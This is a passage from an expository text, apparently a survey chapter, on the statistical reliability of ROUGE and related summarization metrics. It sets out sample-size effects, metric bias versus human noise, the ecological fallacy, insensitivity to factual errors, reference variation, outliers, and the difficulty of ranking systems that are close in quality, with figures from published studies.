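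Lin measured the effect of sample size directly in 2004, using DUC data from 2001. The data covered 142 single documents, and 26 topics on which the systems had summarized several articles together. For each sample size, Lin drew that many summaries from each system at random, 1,000 times. Each time, he calculated the correlation between the systems' average ROUGE scores and the average coverage marks that NIST's assessors had given. For ROUGE-1 on single documents, with stemming and without common words, the average Pearson correlations were:

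| Documents | 1 | 6 | 21 | 41 | 86 | 136 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reference | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Three references | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

The curve has the shape the model predicts, rising steeply at first and then slowly. It starts especially low because the human averages also come from small samples and are noisy.

Lin then asked how many documents are enough. With 12 systems, a correlation must exceed 0.576 to be significantly different from zero. With one reference, the average correlation passed 0.576 at 31 documents. Lin also set a stricter test, requiring the correlation to exceed 0.576 even after subtracting half the width of its 95% confidence interval. Passing it took 86 documents with one reference and 71 with three. For summaries of several articles, it took 10 topics with one reference and 9 with three. ROUGE-SU4, which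 counts single words and pairs of words up to four words apart, needed 86 documents with one reference and 66 with three, or 18 and 13 topics for summaries of several articles.

These are the numbers of documents needed to show that ROUGE agrees with the assessors at all, and more are needed to show that it agrees well. At 86 documents, the confidence interval for ROUGE-1 was still 0.39 wide. The numbers may also be too low, because random draws treat the documents as independent. DUC's documents came in groups on the same topic, such as Hurricane Andrew or mad cow disease, and shared errors within a group would make a sample of 86 less informative than 86 independent documents.

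In Lin's data, adding documents also improves the correlation more than adding references does for about the same effort. Writing three references for each of 21 documents takes 63 summaries and gives a correlation of 0.54, while writing one reference for each of 61 documents gives 0.72. Extra references reduce only the noise from one writer's choice of content and wording, while extra documents reduce all of the noise, including the effect of which articles a system happened to handle well. With a single summary there is nothing to average over, and Lin concluded that finding out what is wrong with individual summaries would require multiple references.

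### Steady metrics and noisy people

Lin's correlation rose by only 0.05 between 86 and 136 documents. To find out how much of a metric's error remains after averaging, Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, treated human judgements and metrics as two ways of estimating the average score a system would get from unlimited human judgements. The average of a limited number of human judgements is unbiased, meaning its errors cancel out on average, but it varies widely between samples. A metric's average varies little, because scoring thousands of outputs costs almost nothing, but it settles on the wrong value.

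A researcher choosing between two systems needs to know only which is better, and can sometimes pick the better one more reliably with a slightly biased, low-variance estimate than with an unbiased but noisy one. Suppose system A is 1 point better than B. If the human estimate of the gap is centred on 1 with a standard error of 2, it will favour B about 31% of the time. A metric whose bias shrinks the gap to 0.5, with a standard error of 0.2, will favour B less than 1% of the time. But if the bias is 1.5 points against A, the metric's estimate is centred on −0.5, and it will favour B more than 99% of the time.

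Wei and Jia measured how often each metric picks the wrong system of a pair, and split this error into three parts. Bias is the share of pairs the metric would still get wrong with unlimited outputs to score. Variance is the effect of scoring only a limited test set, and label noise is the effect of checking the metric against a limited number of human judgements. They estimated all three by redrawing the data 10,000 times. Their translation data covered 1,324 pairs of systems translating into English, from the 2016 to 2019 editions of WMT, a yearly machine translation contest. Their summaries came from a version of SummEval with 17 systems, or 136 pairs, and the human score was the experts' average over the four qualities. They used ROUGE-4, which counts runs of four words.

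| | Total error | Bias | Variance | Label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE, summaries | 0.296 | 0.294 | 0.008 | −0.006 |
| METEOR, summaries | 0.296 | 0.287 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| BERTScore, summaries | 0.330 | 0.338 | −0.004 | −0.004 |
| People, summaries | 0.067 | 0 | 0.046 | 0.022 |
| BERTScore, translation | 0.102 | 0.086 | 0.013 | 0.003 |
| BLEU, translation | 0.141 | 0.127 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
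| People, translation | 0.065 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.019 |

A part can be negative because an unusual sample of documents may lead a metric to rank two systems correctly even though it would rank them incorrectly over many documents.

Nearly all of ROUGE's error on summaries is bias. The figure of 0.294 means it would rank 40 of the 136 system pairs wrongly even with unlimited documents, which corresponds to a system-level tau of about 0.41. In an appendix, Wei and Jia give 0.221, or 30 pairs, for what appears to be the same quantity, and they do not explain the difference. By either figure, SummEval's 100 documents already remove most of the noise, so adding more would hardly help. This fits Lin's results, where most of the gain came before 100 documents.

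The result also helps to explain why ROUGE-1's system-level correlation on SummEval was only about 0.6, not the 0.89 of the first illustrative case. If that case's other values stay the same, a correlation of 0.6 requires a b of about 1.3, which is larger than the differences between the systems. Alternatively, b could stay at 0.3 if Q were only about 0.4. Because the limit depends only on the ratio of b to Q, we cannot tell from the correlation alone whether the metric is strongly biased or the systems are similar in quality.

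### How many human judgements a metric is worth

Human error shrinks with each added judgement but a metric's bias is fixed, so the metric is the better guide below some number of judgements. In the translation data, BERTScore picked the better system as reliably as about 600 human judgements per system. Single ratings on the 100-point scale had a standard deviation of about 29 points, so an average of 600 has a standard error of about 1.2 points. To match that, BERTScore must have a small bias.

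Much of the variation in human ratings comes from real differences in quality between translations. Wei and Jia used repeated ratings of the same translation to separate these differences from judges' inconsistency. In the 2019 data, the standard deviations were about 19 points for real differences and 21 for inconsistency. Even a perfect annotator, who always gave the true score, would therefore need to rate many translations to estimate a system's average. BERTScore was about as useful as 300 judgements from such an annotator. Detecting a 1-point difference between two systems would take at least 10,000 judgements, and the top five Chinese-to-English systems in 2019 were within 3 points of one another. When systems are that close, a metric may be the only practical guide.

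On the SummEval summaries, no metric came close to the experts at any number of expert judgements. The experts were more consistent than the translation judges, and the metrics had three to four times as much bias as BERTScore had in translation. Wei and Jia's data therefore show that some translation metrics can compare systems better than small human evaluations can, but they do not show this for summarization.

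A steady metric can also make a wrong answer look certain. In the translation data, BERTScore showed a statistically significant difference for more than half of the system pairs whose human scores did not differ significantly. A significance test measures only how much the metric's average would change with another sample, so it cannot detect bias in the metric. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) took the human scores on a full set of translations as the truth, drew smaller samples and used a metric alone to calculate 95% confidence intervals for the gap between two systems. With GEMBA, a metric based on a large language model, the intervals were very narrow and contained the true gap only about 30% of the time.

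### If the human judgements are biased too

Wei and Jia's figures all assume that human judgements are unbiased, so that enough of them would converge on the truth. They acknowledge that this is a convention. Changing the question that judges answer, or replacing crowd workers with professional linguists, can change the ranking of translation systems. In the 2020 WMT contest, the first human evaluation disagreed with most metrics about one pair of systems, and a second evaluation agreed with the metrics. Wei and Jia explain such cases by the scatter in human ratings, but bias among the first judges would also explain the disagreement.

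If the assumption fails, the figures no longer measure error against true quality. The 0.294 for ROUGE becomes a rate of disagreement with three experts, and crowd workers' ratings of the same summaries would give a different figure, since they had almost no correlation with the experts' ratings. The 600 judgements would also mean something different, because if crowd workers consistently prefer the wrong kind of translation, more ratings make the average steadier but not more accurate, and a metric could be more accurate than any number of ratings. Wei and Jia cite a later study in which some metrics agreed with professional linguists better than crowd workers did.

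In this model, biased judges can make a metric look either worse or better than it is. Suppose that in the first illustrative case the judges have a bias as large as the metric's but unrelated to it. The metric's correlation with the judges' scores can then be at most 0.92, although its correlation with true quality can reach 0.96. Now suppose that the systems are as similar as in the second case and that the judges and the metric share the same bias, perhaps because both reward longer summaries. With enough documents, their average scores would agree perfectly, but both would have a correlation of only 0.55 with true quality. High agreement with human scores is therefore evidence of validity only to the extent that the judges do not share the metric's faults.

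### Averages and the ecological fallacy

Even a sound system-level correlation does not show how well a metric scores single summaries. Inferring facts about individuals from group averages is a mistake known as the ecological fallacy. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) gave the classic example, using the 1930 United States census. Among people aged ten and over, about 10% of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3% of the native-born, so the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy among individuals was positive, at 0.118. But the correlation between the percentages of foreign-born and illiterate residents was −0.526 across states and −0.619 across the nine larger census divisions. (Corrected data later moved the state figure to −0.46.) States with more immigrants had less illiteracy because immigrants tended to settle where the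 native-born population was more literate.

Averaging can strengthen a correlation without reversing its sign. Robinson found that the correlation between race and illiteracy was 0.203 among individuals, 0.773 among states and 0.946 among divisions. *Religiosity and teen birth rate in the United States* notes that correlations between averages tend to be high partly because averaging cancels individual noise. It found that more religious states have higher teenage birth rates, but warns against concluding that religious teenagers are more likely to get pregnant.

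In summary evaluation, a system corresponds to a state and a summary to a resident. Anyone who concludes from a high system-level correlation that ROUGE can pick the better of two summaries makes the same mistake. In the first illustrative case, if the scores follow a bell curve, the metric would rank 85% of system pairs correctly after 100 documents, but only 61% of pairs of summaries of the same document. Defenders of ROUGE who claim only that it can rank systems do not commit the fallacy, because their conclusion is about the same averages they tested.

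## How a poor summary earns a high score

Defenders of ROUGE can accept many mistakes on single summaries, as long as the mistakes don't consistently favour the same system. Whether they favour one system depends on their causes, most of which the sentence about the court and the drug illustrates.

### False sentences and true paraphrases

For the reference "the court upheld the ban on the drug", a summary that replaces "upheld" with "kept" scores 7/8 on ROUGE-1 and 5/7 on ROUGE-2. A summary that replaces it with "lifted" gets the same scores despite reporting the opposite ruling, because ROUGE counts only matching words and word sequences.

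An accurate summary that uses different words scores much lower. "Judges left the prohibition of the medicine in place" shares only two words with the reference, both "the". Its ROUGE-1 precision is 2/9 and its recall is 2/8, which gives an F1 of 4/17. No pair of neighbouring words matches, so its ROUGE-2 is 0.

| Summary | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the court kept the ban on the drug | yes | 0.88 | 0.71 |
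| the court lifted the ban on the drug | no | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| the court upheld the ban on the film | no | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| the court never upheld the ban on the drug | no | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| judges left the prohibition of the medicine in place | yes | 0.24 | 0 |

Every false sentence here scores at least as high as both true ones. Negation is the worst case, because the sentence with "never upheld" keeps every word of the reference and adds one. If ROUGE is set to ignore common words and its list of them includes "never", that sentence scores a perfect 1.

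Such cases weaken ROUGE as a measure of meaning in general. *Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) compared metrics with people's ratings of how similar pairs of sentences were in meaning. ROUGE had a correlation of 0.47 with the ratings, and a language model adapted to the task had a correlation of 0.92.

A false word lowers the score less in a longer text. In *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o put a factual error into every sentence of the reference summaries for a set of film scripts, changing as few words as possible. The corrupted summaries still scored 81.6 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, while summaries that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the scripts scored 12.7. Yet by the researchers' own factual check, 81% of the statements in the GPT-4o-mini summaries were correct, against 41% in the corrupted ones. No real system writes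 a near-copy of the reference, so a gap this wide would not occur in practice.

BERTScore gives the "prohibition" sentence partial credit, but it penalizes the "lifted" one only slightly. Words with opposite meanings tend to occur in similar contexts, so their embeddings are often close. The corrupted film summaries scored 92.2 on BERTScore.

The penalty for rewording is partly noise, since a paraphrase sometimes matches the reference writer's words. But it also creates system bias, because a system that habitually rewords will lose points on most documents, while one that copies will gain points whenever the reference writer also stayed close to the article. *LLM-ReSum* found a likely case among six models that summarized patents. Three mostly copied long phrases or whole sentences, and they got high ROUGE scores but low ratings for clarity. The study describes its evaluation as reference-free,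 so ROUGE may have compared the summaries with the patents themselves, which would favour copying even more.

Copying is most defensible in patent summaries, because replacing a technical term can change what a patent covers. ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.80 with the accuracy ratings on patents, but with so few systems this was not statistically significant.

### Wrong names and reversed facts

To measure how far factual errors lower a score, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, planted up to three errors in each of 500 reference summaries from CNN/DailyMail. Some errors involved names and other entities, and others changed the meaning in another way, such as by replacing "increased" with "decreased". They compared each version with the source article instead of a reference, which is why the ROUGE scores are low:

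| | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | 14.33 | 8.08 | 84.36 |
| Up to three entity errors | 13.82 | 7.35 | 83.77 |
| Up to three other errors | 14.38 | 7.62 | 83.90 |
| Random summary from the collection | 5.85 | 0.47 | 78.16 |

The errors that did not involve entities slightly raised ROUGE-1. ROUGE-2 did better, falling with each added error of either kind, but even three errors lowered it by less than a tenth of the gap between its starting score and the score of a random summary.

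*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) warns that planted errors are an imperfect test because they rarely resemble the ones real systems make. But the results for real errors are similar. Gabriel and colleagues also marked the errors in 500 machine-written summaries, half of news articles and half of conversations. A useful metric should have a clearly negative correlation with the errors. The correlation for ROUGE-1 was 0.07 on the news and 0.01 on the conversations, and for ROUGE-2 it was −0.10 and −0.03. None of these correlations was statistically significant.

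*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Abstractive Summarization with Semantic-Driven Cloze Reward* (2020) reports that summaries with more invented content tended to score slightly higher on ROUGE, and suggests this is because reference writers also add facts that are not in the article. On Jeong and colleagues' data, ROUGE's Spearman correlation with human judgements of factual accuracy was 0.25 to 0.31 for summaries of short stories, but −0.20 to −0.04 for summaries of whole books.

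Systems make factual errors at different rates, so ROUGE's insensitivity to those errors can affect how it ranks them. Suppose two systems write 50-word summaries, the references are also 50 words long, and one system gets a word wrong in 30% of its summaries. Each wrong word lowers a summary's ROUGE-1 score by at most 1/50 and its ROUGE-2 score by at most 2/49, since it breaks two word pairs. Averaged over all documents, the errors lower that system's scores by at most 0.006 on ROUGE-1 and 0.012 on ROUGE-2. Owczarzak and colleagues found that ROUGE-2 ranked the wrong system higher about half the time when the gap was below 0.013.

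The insensitivity therefore biases scores in favour of whichever system makes more errors. In *Sensitivity of BLANC to human-scored qualities of text summaries* (2020), annotators found 65 factual errors in 44 of 300 summaries, most often a wrong name. Abstractive summaries had the most errors and extractive ones the fewest. Abstractive systems thus lose points for rewording but escape most of the penalty for mistakes. These two biases partly offset each other, but they need not be equal.

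### How often summaries were wrong in 2019

The problem became prominent when neural abstractive systems took over. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, checked 200 summaries by such systems against the articles and found factual errors in 60 of them. One article described how Brady Olson, a teacher, tackled a student who had opened fire at a school in Washington State. The summary identified Olson as the shooter. Nearly all its words came from the article, so a metric that counts matching words would barely penalize the error.

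Kryściński and colleagues also had five people rate each summary from 13 systems on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, using the same four qualities as SummEval. With one reference per article, the Pearson correlation between ROUGE and the ratings was between 0.03 and 0.08 for every quality and every version of ROUGE they tried. When they compared rankings of the models, Kendall's tau was 0.27 to 0.31. It was higher for the extractive systems alone, at 0.42 to 0.49, as one would expect if much of ROUGE's trouble comes from rewording.

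These low figures are only partly due to ROUGE. The raters were ordinary English speakers, and SummEval showed how far such ratings can differ from those of experts. The 30% error rate also comes from systems built in 2017 and 2018. Even so, the study showed that researchers were measuring progress with a score that barely changed when summaries had a common and serious fault.

### Scrambled and repetitive text

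ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so a summary can reverse the reference's meaning and still get a perfect score. If the reference is "the court overruled the agency" and a system writes "the agency overruled the court", ROUGE-1 is 5/5, ROUGE-2 is 3/4 and ROUGE-L is 3/5.

Even ROUGE-L changes little when a long summary is disordered. *SNaC* (2022) took book summaries written by an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters and damaged them in three ways. One version put the sentences in random order, and another repeated half of them. The third contained only the names from the summary, followed by common word pairs such as "of the" and "then he".

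| | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine summary | 41.9 | 11.0 | 17.1 | 0.51 |
| Sentences shuffled | 41.9 | 11.0 | 15.6 | 0.51 |
| Half the sentences repeated | 44.7 | 10.6 | 17.2 | 0.49 |
| Names and common word pairs | 42.8 | 10.1 | 16.3 | 0.26 |
| Another human-written summary | 45.8 | 12.5 | 17.9 | 0.53 |

The list of names and word pairs scores higher than the real summary on ROUGE-1 and less than three points below a human-written summary on ROUGE-2. BERTScore is the only metric that falls sharply, and it does so only for the version without sentences.

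ROUGE's errors on hard-to-read summaries are also mostly system bias. A system that repeats itself or writes incoherently tends to do so on many documents, and ROUGE will overrate it on all of them. This bias matters less when the competing systems all write fluently, because their summaries then differ little in readability.

### Good content that the reference leaves out

A summary can also lose points for a correct and important fact that the reference writer left out. If the reference is "The court upheld the ban on the drug," the summary "The court upheld the ban on the drug on Monday" has a ROUGE-1 recall of 8/8, a precision of 8/10 and an F1 of 0.89, whether "on Monday" is correct or made up.

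Such omissions are common because people disagree about what matters. Kryściński and colleagues asked five people to summarize each of 100 news articles and mark the sentences they based their summaries on. Of an average of 16.6 sentences per article, 5.4 were marked by at least one person, but only 0.6 by three or more. When the writers had to answer three set questions about the article, that last number rose to 1.4. One article reported that the illuminated letters from the old Yankee Stadium had failed to sell at auction. One writer mentioned that Mets memorabilia was also on sale, and another gave the year the letters went up. A system that chose either detail would score well against one reference and badly against the other.

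This kind of error is the most likely to cancel out, unless the reference writers all share the same habits. Journalists wrote all of CNN/DailyMail's references as highlights for their own websites, so a system that imitates that style has an advantage on every article.

Poor references add their own errors. Kryściński and colleagues estimated that 4.2% of the references in the CNN/DailyMail test set are flawed, for example because they contain links to other articles. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024) tested how bad references affect ROUGE-1 by replacing a growing number of references with three random sentences from the source document. ROUGE-1's system-level correlation with human ratings of relevance was sensitive to the replacements.

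### How much depends on the choice of reference

If people write such different summaries, a good human summary may score badly against another good one. *References Matter* tested this on three collections with several references per document: SummEval, 489 news articles from DUC 2004, and 48 documents from GUMSum, which covers 12 genres from news to fiction. The researchers scored each human-written summary against the other references for the same document. The average ROUGE-L was 28.5 out of 100 on SummEval, 27.5 on GUMSum and 24.9 on DUC. A system that wrote as well as the reference writers would therefore probably score below 30.

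The scores also varied widely between writers. For a typical SummEval article, the best and worst human summaries were about 35 points apart on ROUGE-1. The system outputs were all less than 20 points apart, and those of four large language models were closer still. The comparison is rough because each human summary was scored against one fewer reference than the system outputs were. But it suggests that on a single document, the choice of reference can affect a score more than the choice of system.

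Averaging removes only some of this variation. To see how much is left, the researchers drew one reference at random for each document, ranked the systems by their average scores, and repeated this 100 times. They then calculated Kendall's tau between the rankings. On SummEval, with 16 older systems and the four language models, the average tau was:

| Metric | Average tau between rankings |
|---|---|
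| BLEU | 0.38 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.56 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 |
| METEOR | 0.76 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 |

Switching between two equally reasonable sets of references changed the order of about a quarter of system pairs under ROUGE-1, but only about 7% under BLEURT, a language model trained on human ratings. A stable ranking isn't necessarily correct, though. On individual SummEval summaries with one reference, BLEURT scores typically agreed with human ratings less than ROUGE scores did.

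On DUC the ROUGE-1 rankings hardly changed, with a tau of 0.99. The researchers attribute this to DUC's strict length limit of 75 characters. The larger number of documents may also have helped, since chance matters less over 489 documents than over 100. By the same reasoning, rankings on the full CNN/DailyMail test set should be much steadier than those on SummEval's 100 articles. They would still depend on a single kind of reference, and those references are not especially good. The original highlights scored below nearly all the systems on the word-overlap metrics when the researchers compared them with SummEval's ten crowd-written references.

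The study also tested whether metrics agree with people about summaries by large language models. Three master's students in computational linguistics rated five human-written summaries of each of the 48 GUMSum documents, along with summaries by Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and two smaller open models. On single summaries, metric scores correlated weakly or not at all with the ratings, and the correlations were generally lower than for the older systems in SummEval.

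One reason may be that the summaries were all good. The models' average ratings ran from 4.07 to 4.82 out of 5, so a metric had few differences to detect. The human-written references scored slightly lower than Claude 3.5's summaries, with 4.54 against 4.75 for coherence and 4.22 against 4.26 for relevance. When references are no better than the summaries being tested, similarity to them is weak evidence of quality.

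The GUMSum sample is small, with only four models and 48 documents, and newer models have since replaced all four. Because there were so few systems, the researchers did not calculate a system-level correlation for GUMSum, so the study cannot show whether ROUGE ranks language models correctly. The rankings are also based on only six pairs of models, so the reference effects on GUMSum are much less certain than those on SummEval.

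### Whether more references help

Extra references, one proposed remedy for these results, reduce the penalty for rewording but do little to expose a false statement. Suppose another person summarizes the ruling as "judges kept the ban on the medicine in place". The "prohibition" sentence shares six of its nine words with this reference, so its ROUGE-1 rises from 0.24 to 0.67 if the software keeps the higher score. The false "lifted" sentence keeps its 0.88 from the first reference. If the software averages the two scores instead, the true sentence gets 0.45 and the false one 0.67.

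Because references are expensive, Tang, Lu and colleagues (*Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, 2023) used a language model to reword each existing one in ten ways, for example by changing the sentence structure or level of formality. They scored each summary against these references and kept the highest score. On SummEval, this raised agreement with human ratings on single summaries for nearly every combination of metric and quality, including for an LLM judge that uses references. They give exact figures for Chinese-to-English translation, where BLEU's tau on single sentences rose from 0.145 to 0.194 and BERTScore's from 0.316 to 0.342. The gains levelled off for the learned metrics, and the researchers suggest that more than 20 references would not be worth the cost.

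Rewording a reference adds new words but no new content. If the original omits an important fact, all ten versions will omit it too, whereas a reference written by a second person might include it. *References Matter* also warns that language models write less varied text than people do.

Using more human-written references has produced mixed results. In *References Matter*, when ROUGE kept only the highest score across references for each summary, it needed five to ten references per article on SummEval to rank systems as consistently as BERTScore did with one. Averaging the scores worked better, and ROUGE-L then overtook BERTScore when both used more than three references. Agreement with human ratings of individual summaries rose steadily with the number of references on SummEval, but stayed flat or fell slightly on GUMSum.

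Kryściński and colleagues had also found that the correlation fell as references were added. For extractive systems, ROUGE-1's Pearson correlation with relevance ratings dropped from 0.14 with one reference to 0.09 with five and 0.06 with ten. They called the result surprising and did not explain it. The ratings may be responsible, since theirs came from crowd workers and SummEval's came from experts.

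More references also improved most system-level correlations on SummEval. The main exception was ROUGE when only the highest score across references was kept, particularly when humans rated consistency. That fits the example of the "lifted" sentence, because adding references could not lower its score.

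## When the systems compared are close in quality

Researchers usually want to know whether a new summarization system is better than a strong one from the year before, and the two are often close in quality. A metric can separate good systems from bad ones and still rank two good ones little better than chance. Much of the evidence for ROUGE comes from collections that mix strong and weak systems, so it mostly concerns the easier task of telling good systems from bad ones, which researchers seldom need a metric for.

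### Why closer systems are harder to rank

Averaging over thousands of documents removes noise but not the metric's bias for or against particular systems. Suppose this bias shifts the ROUGE gap between two systems by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points on a 100-point scale. If the gap would be 5 points without the bias, the shift reverses the order of the two systems in about 0.6% of such pairs. If the gap would be half a point, the shift reverses the order in about 40%.

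Correlations depend on the gaps between systems in the same way. When the systems are spread over 20 points, most pairs are far apart and the metric orders nearly all of them correctly. Among only the best few systems, most pairs are close, so the correlation is lower even though the metric's errors are no larger. Statisticians call this restriction of range. It is also why height is a poor guide to skill among professional basketball players, nearly all of whom are tall.

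### How one bad system can inflate a correlation

Here are invented scores for five systems:

| | Human average | Metric average |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 4.0 | 39 |
| System B | 4.1 | 43 |
| System C | 4.2 | 37 |
| System D | 4.3 | 41 |
| System E | 2.0 | 20 |

Among A, B, C and D, the metric orders three of the six pairs correctly and three wrongly, and both Pearson's r and Kendall's tau are exactly 0. With E included, Pearson's r rises to 0.96. Pearson's r depends on squared distances from the average, and E supplies at least three-quarters of their total in each column, so r mostly reflects E's low quality and low metric score. Tau rises only to 0.4, because every pair counts equally and E adds four correctly ordered pairs to the original six. An outlier can also make the correlation strongly negative. If the metric had given E a score of 60, Pearson's r would be −0.96.

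Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found real cases of both kinds in the 2019 WMT translation contest. To identify outliers, they measured how far each system's human score lay from the median, divided that distance by 1.483 times the median distance, and removed any system whose result exceeded 2.5. E's result would be about 14. An ordinary standard score would miss E, because E itself lowers the mean and widens the spread, which leaves it only 1.8 standard deviations below the mean. Mathur and colleagues looked for outliers only in the human scores, since a system that the metric badly misjudges is evidence about the metric.

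These are some of the Pearson correlations before and after removing the outliers. YiSi-1 compares a translation with the reference using embeddings, and YiSi-2 compares it with the original text.

| Translation | Metric | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English to German | YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| English to German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
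| English to Kazakh | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| English to Russian | YiSi-2 | −0.77 | 0.13 |
| Gujarati to English | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

For English to German, two of the 22 systems accounted for nearly all of YiSi-2's apparent success and made BLEU look almost as good as YiSi-1. For English to Russian, YiSi-2 gave one poor system a very high score, which made the correlation strongly negative although the other systems showed almost none. But removing outliers can mislead users. In the Gujarati case, most metrics overrated one bad system, so the higher correlation without it leaves out a real mistake. Mathur and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish the correlation without outliers alongside the usual one.

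Outliers can mislead in the same way when researchers rank metrics instead of systems. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) tests whether data generated by a language model can replace human judgements for ranking metrics. On Czech-to-Ukrainian translation, the two approaches ranked the metrics very similarly. Part of this agreement is an artefact, because ROUGE's default software discards Cyrillic letters. ROUGE metrics therefore fail on Ukrainian, and almost any method would rank them at the bottom.

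### Agreement among the best systems

Rankel, Conroy and colleagues (2013), in *A Decade of Automatic Content Evaluation of News Summaries*, repeated the TAC comparison of Owczarzak and colleagues with only the 30 best systems in each task, roughly those at or above the median. Across all systems, ROUGE-2 had agreed with the responsiveness ratings on more than 80% of pairs of systems and with the Pyramid scores on 89%. Among the top 30, the figures were 63% and 69%, where guessing would give 50%. The best of the eight variants they tried agreed with the responsiveness ratings on 64% of pairs.

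They recommend that researchers at least test whether a ROUGE gap is statistically significant. When they compared significance test results instead of plain rankings, the best variant, ROUGE-4, agreed with responsiveness on 73% of pairs. That improvement comes partly from how agreement is counted, because most pairs of top systems did not differ significantly in the human scores. In one 2011 task only 5 of 435 pairs did, so a metric that never found a difference would have agreed on almost every pair in that task.

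Human responsiveness scores confirmed 24% of the significant differences that ROUGE-1 found. Rankel and colleagues raised the share of confirmed differences by accepting a difference only if it was significant under all four ROUGE variants. On the 2008 to 2010 data, Pyramid scores confirmed 77% of the differences that passed this stricter rule, against 43% for ROUGE-1 alone. But the rule detected only 36% of the differences that were significant by Pyramid score, while ROUGE-1 detected 69%.

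Bhandari and colleagues ran a similar test on newer systems. They ranked the REALSumm systems by human score, kept the best k, and measured the system-level Pearson correlation between metric and human scores as k shrank. For extractive and abstractive systems together, the correlation fell for every metric, and some correlations became negative for the smallest groups. The same happened on the 2008 TAC data. However, ROUGE-2 stayed highly correlated with the human scores among the 14 abstractive systems at every k, and the correlations for ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L rose among the 11 extractive systems as k fell.

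Those exceptions do not fit a simple rule that metrics fail on good systems, but they may be chance. A correlation over four or five systems can take almost any value, which is why Bhandari and colleagues did no significance tests on this experiment. Mathur and colleagues show how unstable such correlations are. For German-to-English translation, BLEU agreed perfectly with human judgments on the systems ranked second to fifth but had a correlation of −1 with them on the top four, although the two groups share three systems.

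### High quality or a narrow range

These results leave open whether metrics fail because modern systems are good or because they are close in quality. Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, argued for the first explanation. He used a search program to produce about 160,000 summaries of the TAC topics, ranging from random text to the highest-scoring summaries it could find for each of five metrics. He computed Kendall's tau between pairs of metrics for each topic. The tau between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L was 0.71 over all the generated summaries and 0.53 over the summaries that TAC's assessors had judged, but −0.19 over the top-scoring summaries. Even for ROUGE-2 and JS-2, which both use pairs of neighbouring words, it dropped from 0.87 to 0.28.

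If metrics disagree with one another in this range, at least some of them must also disagree with human judgments. Peyrard had no human scores in this range, so he could not tell which ones. His selection rule probably added to the disagreement among metrics. It counted a summary as top-scoring if it beat a standard baseline on at least one metric, so a summary with a low ROUGE-2 score was included only if it scored high on another metric.

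The reply came from Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*. They divided the range of scores for each document into three equal parts and computed the agreement within each. Between BERTScore and ROUGE-2, the results were:

| Summaries compared | TAC | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Full range | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Lowest third of the range | 0.24 | 0.32 |
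| Middle third | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Top third | 0.33 | 0.36 |

Agreement between the metrics falls in every third, and it is not lowest in the top third. Peyrard had also found that, among the summaries that beat a given summary on at least one metric, the share that beat it on every metric shrinks as the given summary gets better. Bhandari and colleagues saw the same decline when they replaced the metric scores with random numbers, so the decline is not evidence about the metrics.

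The translation data support the narrow range as the better explanation. Mathur and colleagues moved a window of four or eight systems from the worst to the best and found no consistent trend in metric performance. A metric should therefore be about as unreliable for comparing two mediocre systems as for comparing two excellent ones if the quality gap is the same.

### Gains of half a ROUGE point

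The score gaps that matter in practice are small. Deutsch and colleagues (2022) surveyed 23 papers from 2020 and 2021 that proposed a new summarization system and tested it on CNN/DailyMail. The two best systems in each paper differed by an average of 0.49 ROUGE-1 points out of 100, and only one paper had a gap of more than 1 point.

They then redefined the system-level tau to match. Their version counts only pairs of systems whose metric scores differ by an amount between a lower and an upper limit, whereas the usual version counts every pair. With limits of 0 and 0.5 ROUGE-1 points, it measures how often human judgments agree with ROUGE about gains of the size that papers report.

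| Metric and collection | Tau, all pairs | Tau, close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| ROUGE-1, REALSumm | 0.73 | 0.0 |
| BERTScore, SummEval | 0.77 | 0.42 |

In the two ROUGE rows, close pairs are those less than 0.5 points apart. In the BERTScore row, they are the 20% of pairs with the smallest BERTScore gaps.

SummEval's 16 systems form 120 pairs, and about 24 of them differ by no more than 0.5 ROUGE-1 points. On those 24, ROUGE-1 has a tau of 0.08, which means it ordered about 13 as people did and 11 the other way. Over all 120 pairs, its tau of 0.45 means it ordered about 87 correctly and 33 incorrectly. It therefore got about 74 of the other 96 right, or 77%, and most of its overall correlation on SummEval comes from those pairs. The easy pairs are even easier on REALSumm, where the systems fall into low, middle and high ROUGE groups about 5 points apart,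 with one outlier.

BERTScore also became much less reliable on close pairs, but its tau of 0.42 still means that it ordered about 17 pairs correctly for every 7 it got wrong. Agreement rose steadily for both metrics as Deutsch and colleagues included pairs with larger gaps, and it was nearly perfect for systems separated by large margins.

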